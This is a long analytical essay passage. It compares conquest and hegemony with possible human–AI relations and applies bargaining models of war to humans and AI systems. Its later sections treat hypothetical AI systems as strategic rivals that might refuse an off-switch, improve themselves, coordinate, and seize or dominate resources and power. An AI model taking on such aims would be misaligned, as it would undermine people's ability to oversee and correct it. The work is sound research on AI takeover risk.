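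Kokotajlo denies that the conquistadors had many failures and only a few successes, but Restall writes that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones, and cites early campaigns in Yucatán, Oaxaca and the Amazon. Albuquerque also failed when he attacked Aden in 1513. This left the Red Sea open to his rivals, who by the middle of the century were again shipping large amounts of spice that way. Kokotajlo's conclusion still holds, since he claims only that such conquests are occasionally possible. But the failures matter to anyone using his cases to judge how likely a conquest is.

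The attackers could survive more failures than the defenders. When a Spanish expedition collapsed, the survivors went back to Spain or its island colonies, and others could try again. The Aztecs had no ships to carry the war to Spain and could not recover from losing their capital. This asymmetry would help any attacker whose base the defenders cannot reach, even one that is not much more skilled.

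A Times Higher Education review, *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004), accused Restall of attacking straw men, because earlier historians had already refuted many of the myths he challenges. Later research has mostly moved further in his direction. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (2024), Dyck reviews eight recent books and dismisses as misleading the old question of how so few Spaniards beat such large empires. One of the books describes how Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder, so the technological gap was already closing during the war. Restall now regrets the phrase "native allies", because it was often local leaders who recruited the Spaniards.

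### The East India Company

The English East India Company, a business founded in 1600 to trade in spices, took over most of India with far less fighting of its own. In 1756 the ruler of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured its settlement at Calcutta. The following year Robert Clive, a Company officer, faced Siraj's army of perhaps 50,000 at Plassey with about 3,000 men, roughly two-thirds of them Indian. Clive had already arranged the outcome. Bengal's leading bankers wanted Siraj gone, and Clive had promised the throne to Siraj's general Mir Jafar, who held back much of the army.

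From then on, the Company's expansion depended mostly on money. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, whose forces the Company had just defeated, granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The Company used this revenue to hire Indian soldiers and paid them more reliably than most Indian rulers could. Indian bankers lent to it because it usually repaid. Its officials also offered princes the protection of Company troops for an annual fee, and when a prince fell behind on payments, they took land instead. The ruler of Awadh lost about half his territory this way in 1801. By then the Company's army was approaching 200,000 men, most of them Indian.

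Indians therefore paid for the conquest of India and supplied most of the soldiers. Many who helped had sensible reasons, as the Tlaxcalans did. Bankers wanted a safe borrower, soldiers wanted regular wages and princes wanted protection from their neighbours. No one handed over the country in a single bargain, and by the time the combined effect of these bargains was obvious, few Indian rulers were strong enough to reverse it.

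The Company also needed its Indian soldiers, which gave them some power over it. When they rebelled in 1857, they nearly ended British rule in much of northern India. Britain crushed the revolt with great brutality, and in 1858 Parliament transferred the government of India from the Company to the Crown.

### Hegemony and conquest on the six dimensions

| Dimension | United States after Britain | Spain in Mexico and Peru | East India Company |
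|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Most states outside the Soviet bloc, later nearly all | Two empires and their neighbours | Most of the Indian subcontinent |
| Depth | Rules of trade, finance and security | Independence, land, labour and often life | Taxes, armies and independence |
| Speed | About 70 years from economic lead to leadership | Two years for Tenochtitlan, about 40 for Peru | About a century |
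| Reversibility | High | Spanish rule ended after some 300 years, but the old empires never returned | British rule ended in 1947 |
| Dependence on the weaker | Allies, bases and markets | Local warriors, labour and tribute | Indian soldiers, taxpayers and lenders |
| Voice of the weaker | Diplomacy, and freedom to leave | Petitions and revolt | Petitions, mutiny and, later, mass politics |

Hegemony and conquest differ most clearly in depth. When France pulled out of NATO's military command in 1966 and told American troops to leave, they left, but the Aztecs had no such option with the Spanish. In Bales's terms, the conquered peoples suffered domination, and many also suffered incapacitation, since central Mexico lost well over half its population within a century, mainly to disease. The conquered peoples lost their say over the direction of their own societies, though humanity as a whole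 was not disenfranchised.

Conquest can be much faster than a power transition, but faster conquests do not always go deeper. Tenochtitlan fell within two years of Cortés reaching it, yet Spain did not conquer the last independent Maya kingdom until 1697. The East India Company expanded slowly but ended up with more subjects than Cortés and Pizarro combined.

Every conqueror here also still needed the conquered, who used that need to bargain, a kind of leverage wild animals have never had over people. Tlaxcalan nobles sent embassies to the Spanish king to defend their privileges, and after 1857 the British left the remaining Indian princes on their thrones because they wanted the princes' support.

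## Whether "hegemony" fits relations between species or between humans and machines

Conquered peoples could often bargain with their rulers. A hegemon's allies can usually also refuse its demands, and "hegemony" describes this second kind of relation. Calling humans hegemonic over other animals, or expecting AI to become hegemonic over humans, applies the word to relations its inventors never considered. It will mislead if those relations lack the features that make it useful among states.

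### What hegemony presupposes

Gilpin, Kindleberger, Keohane and Cox disagreed about what makes a state a hegemon, but their theories share some assumptions about the parties. None of them listed these assumptions, so the list below is a reconstruction.

- Recognition: each party treats the other as an actor that can make an agreement and keep or break it.
- Formal independence: the weaker party has its own government, which the leader does not appoint.
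- Rules it can refuse: the weaker party can reject the leader's rules, even if refusing is expensive.
- Possible rivals: someone else could replace the leader, or offer protection and trade on other terms.
- A common scale: both parties have power of the same kind, so that "stronger" has a definite meaning.

Norway after the Second World War met all five. In early 1949 it was choosing between a defence pact with Sweden and Denmark and the American-led alliance that became NATO. American officials had signalled that members of their own alliance would get scarce weapons first, which made the Scandinavian pact less attractive. Norway joined NATO, but it assured the Soviet Union, its neighbour, that it would not allow foreign bases on its soil unless someone attacked or threatened it. The United States had more than forty times Norway's population, but it tolerated this policy and led without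 getting everything it wanted.

These conditions can fail even among states. In 1954 the CIA helped overthrow the elected government of Guatemala, which had redistributed land belonging to an American fruit company. Guatemala stayed formally independent but turned out to have little freedom to refuse.

The table applies the conditions to Norway, to gorillas and to AI systems. "Near parity" means AI systems and human states could each do the other serious damage. "Extreme superiority" means people could do nothing that AI systems would need to take into account. These two columns are conjecture and assume AI systems with aims of their own.

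| Condition | United States and Norway | Humans and gorillas | AI near parity | AI with extreme superiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Yes, by treaty | No | Possible, if AI systems can make promises that bind them | AI systems might understand people but have no reason to deal with them |
| Formal independence | Yes | No | Likely at first | Only while AI systems allow it |
| Rules the weaker can refuse | Yes, at a cost | No, since gorillas cannot know the rules | Yes, at a cost | Refusal would change nothing |
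| Possible rivals | The Soviet Union | None | States and other AI systems | Only other AI systems |
| Common scale of power | Yes | Hardly | Partly: money, energy, computing capacity | Hardly |

Near parity is the only AI case that resembles hegemony. Some weak states keep their independence because attacking them would do the attacker too much harm, and a weaker humanity might keep its independence for the same reason. Bales imagines AI systems leaving the Earth to humans because humans have very destructive weapons and could still use them after being attacked. This would not require the AI systems to care about human welfare.

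At the other extreme, where AI systems are vastly superior to humans, the comparison with states breaks down. The philosopher Goldstein leaves such systems out of his analysis in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* because strategic models don't apply to people who step on ant-hills. The word "hegemony" doesn't apply there either, because it requires followers, and ants don't follow the people who step on their hills.

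### Why humans do not lead gorillas

Humans decide much about how gorillas live. Just over a thousand mountain gorillas survive, all in protected forests in Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Rangers follow many of the groups every day, vets treat them for snare wounds and pneumonia, and tourists pay as much as $1,500 to watch them for an hour. Their numbers have grown under this care.

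But none of it is leadership. A leader has followers, who do something at least partly because the leader wants it or because they accept the leader's rule. Gorillas sometimes walk out of Uganda's Bwindi forest to eat bananas on nearby farms. They never knew there was a boundary, so they have not broken an agreement. They can learn to tolerate people or charge at them, but they cannot object to the rule or ask for a different one. They also could not turn to another species for better terms, as Norway could have turned to Sweden.

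The index that political scientists use to measure national capability also fails as a common scale for humans and gorillas. Gorillas would have a population but score zero on the other five items, which include steel output and number of soldiers. Humans would score higher, but analysts compare two states to learn what one could do to resist the other, and these scores do not show what gorillas could do to resist humans.

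People make the political decisions that affect gorillas. Three governments have to cooperate over forests that cross their borders. When Uganda made Bwindi a national park in 1991, it evicted the Batwa, who had lived in the forest as hunter-gatherers. The Batwa were subject to the government's power in a way that the gorillas were not, because they understood the order and could protest against it. They have since gone to court.

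### Political terms below and above humans

Some political theorists think that words such as "citizen" and "sovereign" should apply to animals. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka propose treating domesticated animals as fellow citizens, because people brought them into human society and made them depend on it. Wild animals would count as sovereign communities with a right to their territory, since they can manage their own lives there. Clearing a forest for farmland would then resemble colonising another country. Animals that live among people without being domesticated, such as pigeons and squirrels, would be something like resident foreigners.

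This argument is about what humans owe to animals. It does not claim that gorillas can negotiate, and people would have to speak for them. Rafi Youatt's *Interspecies Politics* (2020) is more about how politics already works. It argues that relations between states also involve other species, and that theories considering only humans leave much of this out. The wall between the United States and Mexico, for example, stops jaguars as well as migrants. Neither book shows that humans are hegemons over other species, because an animal can be affected by a border without consenting to it.

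In *Sovereignty and the UFO*, the political scientists Wendt and Duvall (2008) observe that people today contest sovereignty only "horizontally", with other people. For thousands of years, many societies believed that gods and nature shared in ruling the world, so the idea that only humans can rule is a historical achievement, not just common sense. Animal rights do not threaten this idea, since "Animals or Nature might deserve rights, but humans will decide that", they write. Animals are safely "beneath" human rule because humans long ago used superior intelligence to domesticate them. Visitors from another planet might be "above" it and able to make sovereign decisions of their own.

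Wendt and Duvall use this to explain why governments have made so little effort to find out what unidentified flying objects (UFOs) are. They claim only that nobody has ruled out that some are alien spacecraft. In their view, a state that took this possibility seriously would have to admit that something other than humans might rule, and its hold on its citizens' loyalty depends on nobody raising that question. They compare the situation to God appearing on Earth, after which people might no longer obey their governments. The result is a taboo that officials follow without conspiring.

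The political scientist Henry Farrell criticised the article on the blog The Monkey Cage, and Duvall and Wendt (2008) defended it there in *But you won't find it that way*. Later events have not supported their explanation, since people continued to obey their governments after the Pentagon opened an office to investigate such sightings in 2022 and NASA published a study in 2023. A simpler explanation for the earlier neglect is that most officials expected the sightings to have ordinary causes, such as weather balloons.

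The distinction between minds beneath and above human rule is more useful than the theory about UFOs. AI systems began beneath it, as property, and according to the species argument they will end up above it, a move no animal has made. Wendt and Duvall also expect that confirmed aliens, even friendly ones, would create great pressure for a world government, because states define themselves partly by their differences from one another. AI would probably create less pressure, because aliens would come from outside every state, while AI systems come from companies based in particular countries, whose governments may see the systems as an advantage over other states.

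### Ruling by consent

Gramsci's kind of hegemony, in which the governed come to see an arrangement as natural or good for them, seems to fit relations between AI and humans better than relations between humans and animals. People cannot persuade a gorilla that a park boundary is fair, but AI systems can at least try to persuade people, because developers train them on human writing and they answer in human languages. This is an inference from Gramsci's theory, not an observation. If it is right, AI systems could gain a form of power over humans that humans never had over gorillas.

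The sociologist Steven Lukes described the ability to shape what people believe and want as a third face of power, after making decisions and setting the agenda. It is the hardest of the three to notice, because people who have been led to want what suits the powerful have nothing to complain about. Bales mentions that AI systems might influence civilisation in this way. He does not count it as disenfranchisement, because humans would still make the decisions, but he thinks it raises similar problems.

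This would amount to hegemony by AI only if the systems had interests or an outlook of their own to spread. A chatbot that repeats its owner's views extends the owner's influence, as a newspaper does. People would also need to come to share some beliefs. Gramsci's ruling class governs through a shared common sense, but an AI system can tell each user something different. Users given different opinions would not share a common sense, unless the habit of trusting the same adviser counts as one.

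Bahrami (2025), a design researcher at Lancaster University, uses the word for nearly the opposite purpose. His "AIgemony" is influence that arises when people and AI systems act on one another, and it makes *certain people* better able to spread stories that serve their interests. His model is the American Dream, the belief that anyone can succeed through hard work. The belief benefits people who are already well placed, and those who fail may blame themselves. AI makes such stories cheaper to produce and easier to tailor, often with data supplied by the people they affect.

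Bahrami thinks that talk of machines overthrowing humans distracts from the companies and governments that hold power now. He also suspects that some people exaggerate the dangers of AI on purpose, for instance to win regulations that suit their firms or to profit from a sense of crisis. He calls this "ethicalisation". He cites Elon Musk's 2014 remark about "summoning the demon" as an example of language that spreads anxiety, whatever Musk intended. On this account, predictions of AI rule can strengthen some people's power over others.

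Bahrami is right that such claims can be useful to the people who make them. An executive who says his product might take over the world is also saying it is very powerful. But a self-serving warning can still be true, and Bahrami does not try to measure how often the alarm is insincere. His evidence that AI slants opinion is also thin. He asked ChatGPT the same question about the right to freedom twice, once for each side of a conflict, and got noticeably different answers. The difference is a reason to look for bias, but it does not show that anyone gained power from it.

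Bahrami's theory also allows for AI to become humans' superior, an outcome he wants people to talk about less. In his account, AI can move from tool to assistant, peer and finally superior, gaining autonomy at each step. He adds that AIgemony is unstable and does not automatically benefit the elite, who may be reading the same selective information as everyone else. If the elite no longer knew which of their opinions came from AI, it would be hard to say the hegemony was still theirs.

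### Who the parties would be

Hegemony is a relation between identifiable parties, and it is not clear that either "AI" or "humanity" is one. Suppose a company runs ten thousand copies of one model, half advising a bank and half advising the bank's regulator. There is one AI system if we count models, two with opposed tasks if we count sets of instructions, and ten thousand if we count running copies. A lawyer would probably ignore all of these and deal with the company.

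Bales notes that nobody has settled how to count AI systems, but says this does not matter for his argument. Goldstein also tries to avoid the problem, with an analysis meant to cover a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical weaker ones, and a union, corporation or government of different systems. He thinks the structure of the game matters more than the structure of its players.

That may be enough to predict a fight, but leadership requires someone who can make commitments. The promises that Norway and the United States exchanged in 1949 passed to every later government in both countries. If a company replaces its model every few months, it is unclear whether a new version would be bound by the old one's agreements, or whether one copy could speak for the rest. The same uncertainty affects the common scale of power, because a company can double the number of copies by renting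 more computers, much faster than a state could double its population.

Goldstein sketches how AI systems might come to act together. They could begin with strikes at companies that use AI workers, then pool money for projects that benefit all of them, vote online, and set up a tax-funded police force for mutual protection. He presents these as possible routes, not a forecast. He also points out that AI systems might lack much of what states have, including cities, civilians and territory. One of his proposals for keeping the peace is to give them some territory, which would make them more like the parties that existing rules of war assume.

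Humanity is not a party in this sense either. It has no government, and it has come closest to acting jointly, as in the eradication of smallpox, through agreements among states. When the Spanish arrived in Mexico, the Aztecs and the Tlaxcalans did not see themselves as one side, and people facing powerful AI systems might not either. Some would be rich because of these systems, and others might think them better rulers than their existing ones.

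Goldstein considers a civil war at least as natural a comparison as a war between states, with humans and AI systems living in the same country like two ethnic groups. Theories about competition between separate states, such as Gilpin's, would then be the wrong ones to use. Gramsci's would fit better, because he wrote about classes within one society, whose members work in the same factories and read the same newspapers.

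### One side's gain and the other's loss

Talk of hegemony also encourages the mistake that Bales found in one argument for human disempowerment, the assumption that humans must lose whatever power AI systems gain. He points out that even if power always came at someone's expense, the losers might be animals or aliens. Domination always comes at someone's expense, because it requires someone to dominate, but power-to need not.

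Measures of national power obscure this difference because they are usually shares of a world total, so one state's share can rise only if another's falls. On Maddison's figures, the United States produced about 27% of the world's output in 1950 and 22% in 1973. American output per head rose by about three-quarters over that period, though many people saw decline in numbers like these. The American share fell because the rest of the world, much of it under American leadership, grew faster.

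The same could happen with AI. Suppose people control output worth 100 and AI systems control none, and some years later people control 200 and AI systems control 800. The human share has fallen from 100% to 20%, while the amount humans have to spend has doubled. A historian of hegemony would record one of the largest power transitions ever, but the shares don't measure whether humans have become less able to live as they wish.

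Still, the 800 might matter a great deal to the people with 200. AI systems could outbid them for land and electricity, or pay for weapons. To make this point, Bales quotes the German sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who wrote that a person who plants trees or poisons forests "decides possibilities and burdens for generations to follow".

Power-to can also become power-over without force. Bales points out that critics accuse the US-backed World Bank and International Monetary Fund, as well as China's Belt and Road programme, of using loans and trade to control weaker countries. AI systems that people depended on for credit or medicine might have similar influence without threatening anyone. "Hegemony" would be most accurate in this case, but establishing it would require evidence about what people depend on and whether they have alternatives. Evidence that AI systems are becoming wealthier or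 more capable would not be enough.

### Empire, domestication, guardianship and domination

Other words may suit these relations better. *Empire* means rule over a foreign people, usually through local intermediaries and for their labour, taxes or land. It fits AI systems that could defeat humans but still needed them to work, which is Bales's Goldilocks zone. It fits gorillas poorly, except in Donaldson and Kymlicka's sense, where settlers want the land and have no use for its inhabitants. Writers on "data colonialism", whom Bahrami discusses, compare firms' collection of personal data to colonists' seizure of territory. The colonisers they describe are companies, so "colonialism" already has a meaning in debates about AI that doesn't involve machines ruling humans.

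*Domestication* means that one species controls another's breeding and the other comes to depend on it. The term fits humans and cattle exactly, and Boudry and Friederich's comparison with dog breeding extends it to AI systems. Some technologists have imagined the roles reversed. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as saying that if people were lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak said in 2015 that he liked the idea of being the family pet and being taken care of all the time. Nothing that exists today comes close to this. Dating apps influence who meets whom, but they don't control human breeding.

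*Guardianship* is a kinder word for a similar inequality. A guardian makes decisions for someone else's benefit, as parents do for small children and as rangers and vets arguably do for mountain gorillas. But a court can remove a human guardian who abuses the role. Nobody could remove a vastly superior AI system, so an AI guardian would lack the safeguard that makes guardianship acceptable.

Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that even a kind superintelligence would be a disaster because it would dominate us. He relies on Philip Pettit's account of domination, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices without having to answer to the other's interests or opinions. A democratic government's power need not be arbitrary in this sense, because citizens can challenge its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow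 it. A pet has no such check on its owner, so a dog may roam the house freely only as long as its owner allows it.

Sparrow argues that a friendly AI could not avoid this by asking people what they want and then doing it, because they would still have no way to stop it if it changed its mind. Even if its designers made sure it would never want to harm anyone, it would still be able to, and in Pettit's theory people would be free only if it *could not* act against them. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on something so much more intelligent, or that a mind with its desires fixed in this way would still be an agent. He also applies Pettit's "eyeball test", under which free people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. People living with a superintelligence would have every reason to flatter it. He concludes that anyone who thinks superintelligence is a real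 possibility has strong reason to halt the research that might lead to it.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the argument would also apply to God. God, as many philosophers of religion understand God, is more powerful than any machine, and nobody can vote God out. If Sparrow is right, people who value freedom should hope that God does not exist, however good God is. Most believers would reject that conclusion, so Luck argues that they must also reject one of Sparrow's premises. He also disputes the point about fixed desires, arguing that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and that this does not make them any less capable of acting for themselves.

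Some people would readily accept Luck's conclusion about God. The journalist Christopher Hitchens, for example, compared heaven to a celestial North Korea. The cases also differ in practice, because people have to decide whether to build a superintelligence but not whether God exists. Luck's objection is strongest against the idea that domination outweighs everything else. A person could agree that a friendly superintelligence would dominate humanity and still prefer it to dying of cancer, just as a patient may accept a surgeon's complete control during an operation, although the patient expects that control to end.

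Domination requires less of the parties than the other terms do. One party must be able to make choices, and another must have unchecked power to interfere in them. The weaker party does not need a government, a treaty or even a language, so the word can apply to a dog, to the Aztecs after 1521 and to people under a superintelligence. Bales thinks it fairly clear that AI systems would have this power over humans if they controlled the main military and economic systems and had no concern for human interests, unless they set up institutions to restrain one another. He finds it much harder to say whether they would use it.

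Domination requires a dominator, so when no one is in control, or the stronger party is merely indifferent, as humans are to most wild animals, Bales's terms "incapacitation" and "disenfranchisement" describe the losses better. "Hegemony" is worth keeping for a narrower case, in which people could still refuse what AI systems offered but mostly chose not to.

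## Models of conflict and trade between humans and AI systems

Two sides can bargain when each can refuse the other's terms, and most disputes between states end that way. Political scientists explain the exceptions with the bargaining model of war. In a 2025 article in *AI and Society*, Goldstein applied this model to humans and AI systems and concluded that the usual reasons for peace might be missing.

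### Why war is a puzzle

War kills people and costs money, whoever wins. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why leaders who know this don't agree in advance on roughly the division that a war would produce, and so avoid fighting. In his example, two people are dividing $100. They can fight over it, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. A fight is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives each of them more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

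More generally, suppose side A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c₁ and c₂, measured as shares of what they are dividing. Both then prefer peace if A's share x lies in this range:

p − c₁ < x < p + c₂

The more damage a war would do to both sides, the wider the range of settlements they would both prefer to fighting. If one side grows stronger, the whole range moves in its favour but stays the same width. As Lake and Wan (2025) write in *Paradigm Shift*, power affects who gains more from a settlement but not how likely war is. Peace with much stronger AI systems could therefore still leave humans with very little.

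Fearon found two main ways in which bargaining between rational leaders can fail. One is that they may disagree about who would win. In the example, no split of the $100 satisfies both people if their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 140%. If both were certain of victory, for instance, each would value the fight at $80. The two sides could compare what they know, but each can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Japan knew far more than Russia did about the forces in north-east Asia. Russian leaders refused real concessions because they didn't believe Japan would dare to attack, and Japan could not have convinced them without revealing how it planned to win.

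The other failure is a commitment problem. Both sides prefer some deal to war, but one of them would later have reason to break the deal, and no court or police force could enforce it. Fearon also considered disputes over things that nobody can divide, such as a throne. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that these are commitment problems too. The two sides could draw lots with the same odds as a war and avoid the losses from fighting, if each could trust the other to accept the result.

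Lake and Wan report that in widely used textbooks, one of which Lake co-wrote, this theory has replaced the older view of war as a pursuit of victory. The main challenge to it comes from research on whether leaders are as rational as the theory assumes.

### A worked example of shifting power

Powell found a common mechanism behind several kinds of commitment problem. A weak side that expects to grow stronger must promise its opponent enough to prevent an attack, but it can break that promise once it has grown stronger. If power shifts far enough and fast enough, the opponent does better by fighting at once than by accepting anything the rising side can credibly promise.

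An example with invented numbers shows how this could apply to AI. Suppose humans and AI systems divide a pot of 100 in each of two periods. Each side loses 10 if they go to war, neither side discounts the future, and a war in the first period settles the division in both. Humans would win a war in the first period with probability 0.8, but in the second with probability 0.3.

Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 to humans. If they stay at peace, they can get at most the whole pot of 100 in the first period. In the second period, AI systems could expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from a war, so they would accept no less than that, which leaves humans at most 40. Peace is worth at most 140 to humans, so they do better by attacking.

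Both sides would still prefer some deals to this war. For example, humans could get 160 over the two periods and AI systems 40, whereas war would give them 150 and 30, respectively. But even if humans took the whole pot in the first period, this deal would require AI systems to accept 40 in the second. Humans have no reason to believe AI systems would accept that, because they could get 60 by fighting.

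The outcome depends on how far the humans' chances fall:

| Humans' chance of winning later | Least AI systems would accept later | Most humans could get later | Peace is worth at most | War now is worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60 | 40 | 140 | 150 | War |
| 0.4 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 150 | Break-even |
| 0.6 | 30 | 70 | 170 | 150 | A deal is possible |

Under Powell's general condition, war occurs when the amount the rising side could secure by fighting grows by more than the two sides together would save by not fighting. In the first row, AI systems could secure 30 now and 60 later, a gain of 30, while avoiding war saves the two sides only 20. A deal becomes possible if the shift in power is small enough or the losses from war are large enough. If war caused each side losses of more than 15, humans would keep the peace even though their chance of winning was about to fall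 to 0.3.

In a version of the model with infinitely many periods and very patient players, war destroys a share d of everything, and the declining side attacks if its opponent's chance of victory is about to jump by more than d ÷ (1 − d). That threshold is 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of everything. If war would destroy half, no jump is large enough, because it would have to exceed 100 percentage points.

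Gradual shifts in power are less likely to cause war in these models. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which each piece of territory a side gains also makes it stronger. The two sides never fight as long as strength changes smoothly, because the weaker side concedes a little at a time. Slow growth in the power of AI systems might prevent a war in the same way, but humans could still lose influence.

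The worked example also assumes that a human victory would last. Goldstein mentions Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons. Iraq then began a larger, secret weapons programme. Knowledge of how to build AI would probably survive a war as well, and if somebody rebuilt the systems, fighting now would be worth less than 150.

### Why humans and AI systems might misjudge each other

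The first of Goldstein's three causes of war is information failure. People mostly judge AI systems by benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war. The fighting might be over networks and data instead of land, and biological weapons would not harm software. Researchers have little insight into how AI systems reach decisions, and the systems may behave differently outside test conditions. They would also act far faster than human commanders, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from.

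He recognises that two sides who are unsure which of them would win can still make a deal if they agree on the odds, but he expects humans and AI systems to disagree about the odds. AI systems may analyse evidence differently from humans. Many people may refuse to believe that a machine could be a real opponent, and so put their own chance of victory at 100%. Bluffing may also work better than usual when nobody can measure an opponent's real strength.

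Only the point about bluffing fits Fearon's strict theory, in which rational parties with the same information reach the same estimate. The overconfident humans are making a mistake, but Goldstein sets out to show that war could happen even if both sides play their best strategies. Leaders do make such mistakes, so this may be his most realistic reason for war, but it depends on human error rather than the logic of bargaining.

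His remedies include better tests of militarily relevant abilities, research into how AI systems work internally, war games, and AI systems designed to analyse data as humans do. But more information can also raise the risk of conflict. Powell points out that before the Second World War, Britain became more willing to fight as it learned what Hitler wanted. Accurate tests of AI systems might reveal that humans had only a few years of superiority left, and in the worked example humans attack because they know this.

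### When AI systems keep improving

Power shifts are the second cause. Power transition theory also treats a rising challenger as dangerous, but the bargaining model explains why the two sides cannot simply make a deal. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI systems to gain power:

- Scaling laws: AI models improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power.
- Emergent capabilities: some abilities appear suddenly as models grow.
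- Recursive self-improvement: AI systems help to build better AI systems, which speeds up further progress.

He considers sudden shifts especially dangerous because they leave the declining side little time to find allies or reach an accommodation. The evidence for sudden jumps in AI ability is disputed. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found that many of these jumps disappeared when researchers gave credit for partly correct answers. Smooth progress on tests could still produce a sudden change in military power. A system that can almost break into a power grid might need only a slight improvement to shut it down.

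Some disputes would be about power itself. If AI systems let people keep an off-switch, for example, people would have the upper hand in every later dispute. Goldstein compares such bargains to the 1967 dispute over the Golan Heights, where holding the high ground would have given either side a military advantage. He also sees no obvious compromise over whether AI systems may improve themselves, because even a limited right to improve would shift some power. Under Powell's condition, though, a concession leads to war only if it shifts power by more than war would cost, so small steps might be acceptable if both sides could check them.

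The proposed remedy is to cap the growth of AI capabilities and stop AI systems from improving other AI systems. In the worked example, this means keeping humans' later chance of winning above 0.4. But the example treats humans as a single party that can make this choice. In practice, companies and states compete, and each has reason to let its own systems improve.

Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of being permanently ready for a Soviet attack might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. If guarding against AI systems took a large share of human income indefinitely, people might similarly prefer to try to eliminate them. Eisenhower decided against attacking, so such costs do not always lead to war.

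### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein's third cause is the lack of focal points, which are options that stand out enough for people to settle on them without discussion. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies use focal points to limit their wars, such as by stopping at a shoreline or not using gas or nuclear weapons at all. Both sides usually do better in a limited war than in a total one, but neither wants to be the only one holding back. With the payoffs in Goldstein's illustration, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

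Such limits tend to work when both sides have something similar to protect. A government may spare enemy cities because it has cities of its own. AI systems might have none, and an attack on a data centre in a human city could kill many people. His main concern here is that a war would escalate, whatever started it.

He proposes creating such similarities by giving AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, and by separating civilian from military systems. He also borrows an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who suggested in 1955 that enemies publish "price lists" for attacks. Each human city might be matched with a cluster of computers, which humans would destroy if AI systems attacked the city.

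Fearon and Powell doubt that problems of this kind explain why wars begin. If two sides want the same outcome, they can usually talk and agree on it. Talking is harder once a war has started, but AI systems that understand human languages could at least try. AI systems may also have more to lose than Goldstein suggests. Data centres are expensive, are in known locations and depend on power stations and chip factories. An AI system might survive the loss of one data centre by running elsewhere, but not the loss of most of them.

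### Where the bargaining model stops applying

Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He excludes much weaker systems because they would pose little risk, and vastly stronger ones because the stronger side loses less in a conflict as the gap in power grows, which he illustrates with people stepping on anthills.

Fearon's formula still gives an answer near this limit. If AI systems had a 99% chance of winning and war would cost them 0.1% of everything at stake, they would accept no less than 98.9% of it, leaving humans at most 1.1%. As the AI systems' chance of victory approaches certainty and their costs approach zero, the human share also approaches zero, so any peaceful settlement would require humans to give up almost everything.

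In Bales's middle range of capability, the "Goldilocks zone", AI systems could control people and would still gain from doing so. Even there, trade might be a better option than force, because it could get an AI system the same labour with less risk of retaliation from humans and any AI systems on their side.

He does not claim that trade would always take fewer resources than conflict, and history gives reason to doubt it. The Spanish in Mexico and Peru needed local labour and took much of it by force. Bales also suggests that the danger might be temporary, since an AI system might disempower people while it was in the middle range, then leave them alone once it no longer needed or feared them.

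AI systems beyond the middle range could still take the land and energy that people need to live. Bargaining would offer people little protection in that case, because they could neither threaten the AI systems nor offer them anything the systems wanted.

### Rights for AI systems as a basis for trade

Goldstein suggests making peace more valuable by giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts. He developed this idea with Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. People can switch off an AI system they don't trust, and the system has no legal claim to anything it earns, so neither side has much reason to refrain from attacking.

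Salib and Goldstein's solution is to give AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. Humans and AI systems could then make many small trades. Neither side would have to trust the other with much at once, and a side that cheated would lose the benefits of later trades. They think that a right not to be mistreated, like those some animals have, would do little to prevent conflict. Their argument is about human safety and does not depend on whether AI systems can suffer.

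In the worked example, trade could make peace the better choice for humans. Suppose it adds 10 to the pot in each period of peace, and humans would still have only a 0.3 chance of winning a later war. Peace is then worth up to 110 + 50 = 160 to humans, more than the 150 they could expect from war. But AI systems might spend their earnings on computers or weapons. If this reduced the humans' later chance of winning to 0.1, peace would be worth at most 110 + 30 = 140, and humans would again do better by attacking. Property rights can therefore cause the kind of power shift Goldstein warns about.

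Enforcement is another difficulty. A contract between two companies is useful partly because a court can make either one pay. Human courts could protect the property of AI systems while humans were stronger, though a later government might take it away. If AI systems became stronger than the state, they could ignore any ruling against them, and people's property would depend on the AI systems' goodwill.

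It is also unclear what people would sell to much more capable machines. Economists answer that, under the principle of comparative advantage, even a party that is worse at everything can usually find something to trade. A surgeon who types faster than her assistant still gains by paying him to type, because her own time is limited. But the principle does not guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960 as tractors and cars replaced them.

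The difference in ability between AI systems and humans might matter less than the anthill comparison implies. In *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023), Katja Grace argued that ants could do many useful jobs for people, such as cleaning inside narrow pipes, and that the main reason people don't hire them is that the two cannot communicate. AI systems and humans are able to communicate. But a builder who could hire ants to clean might still destroy their nest to build a house if the land was worth more to him than their work.

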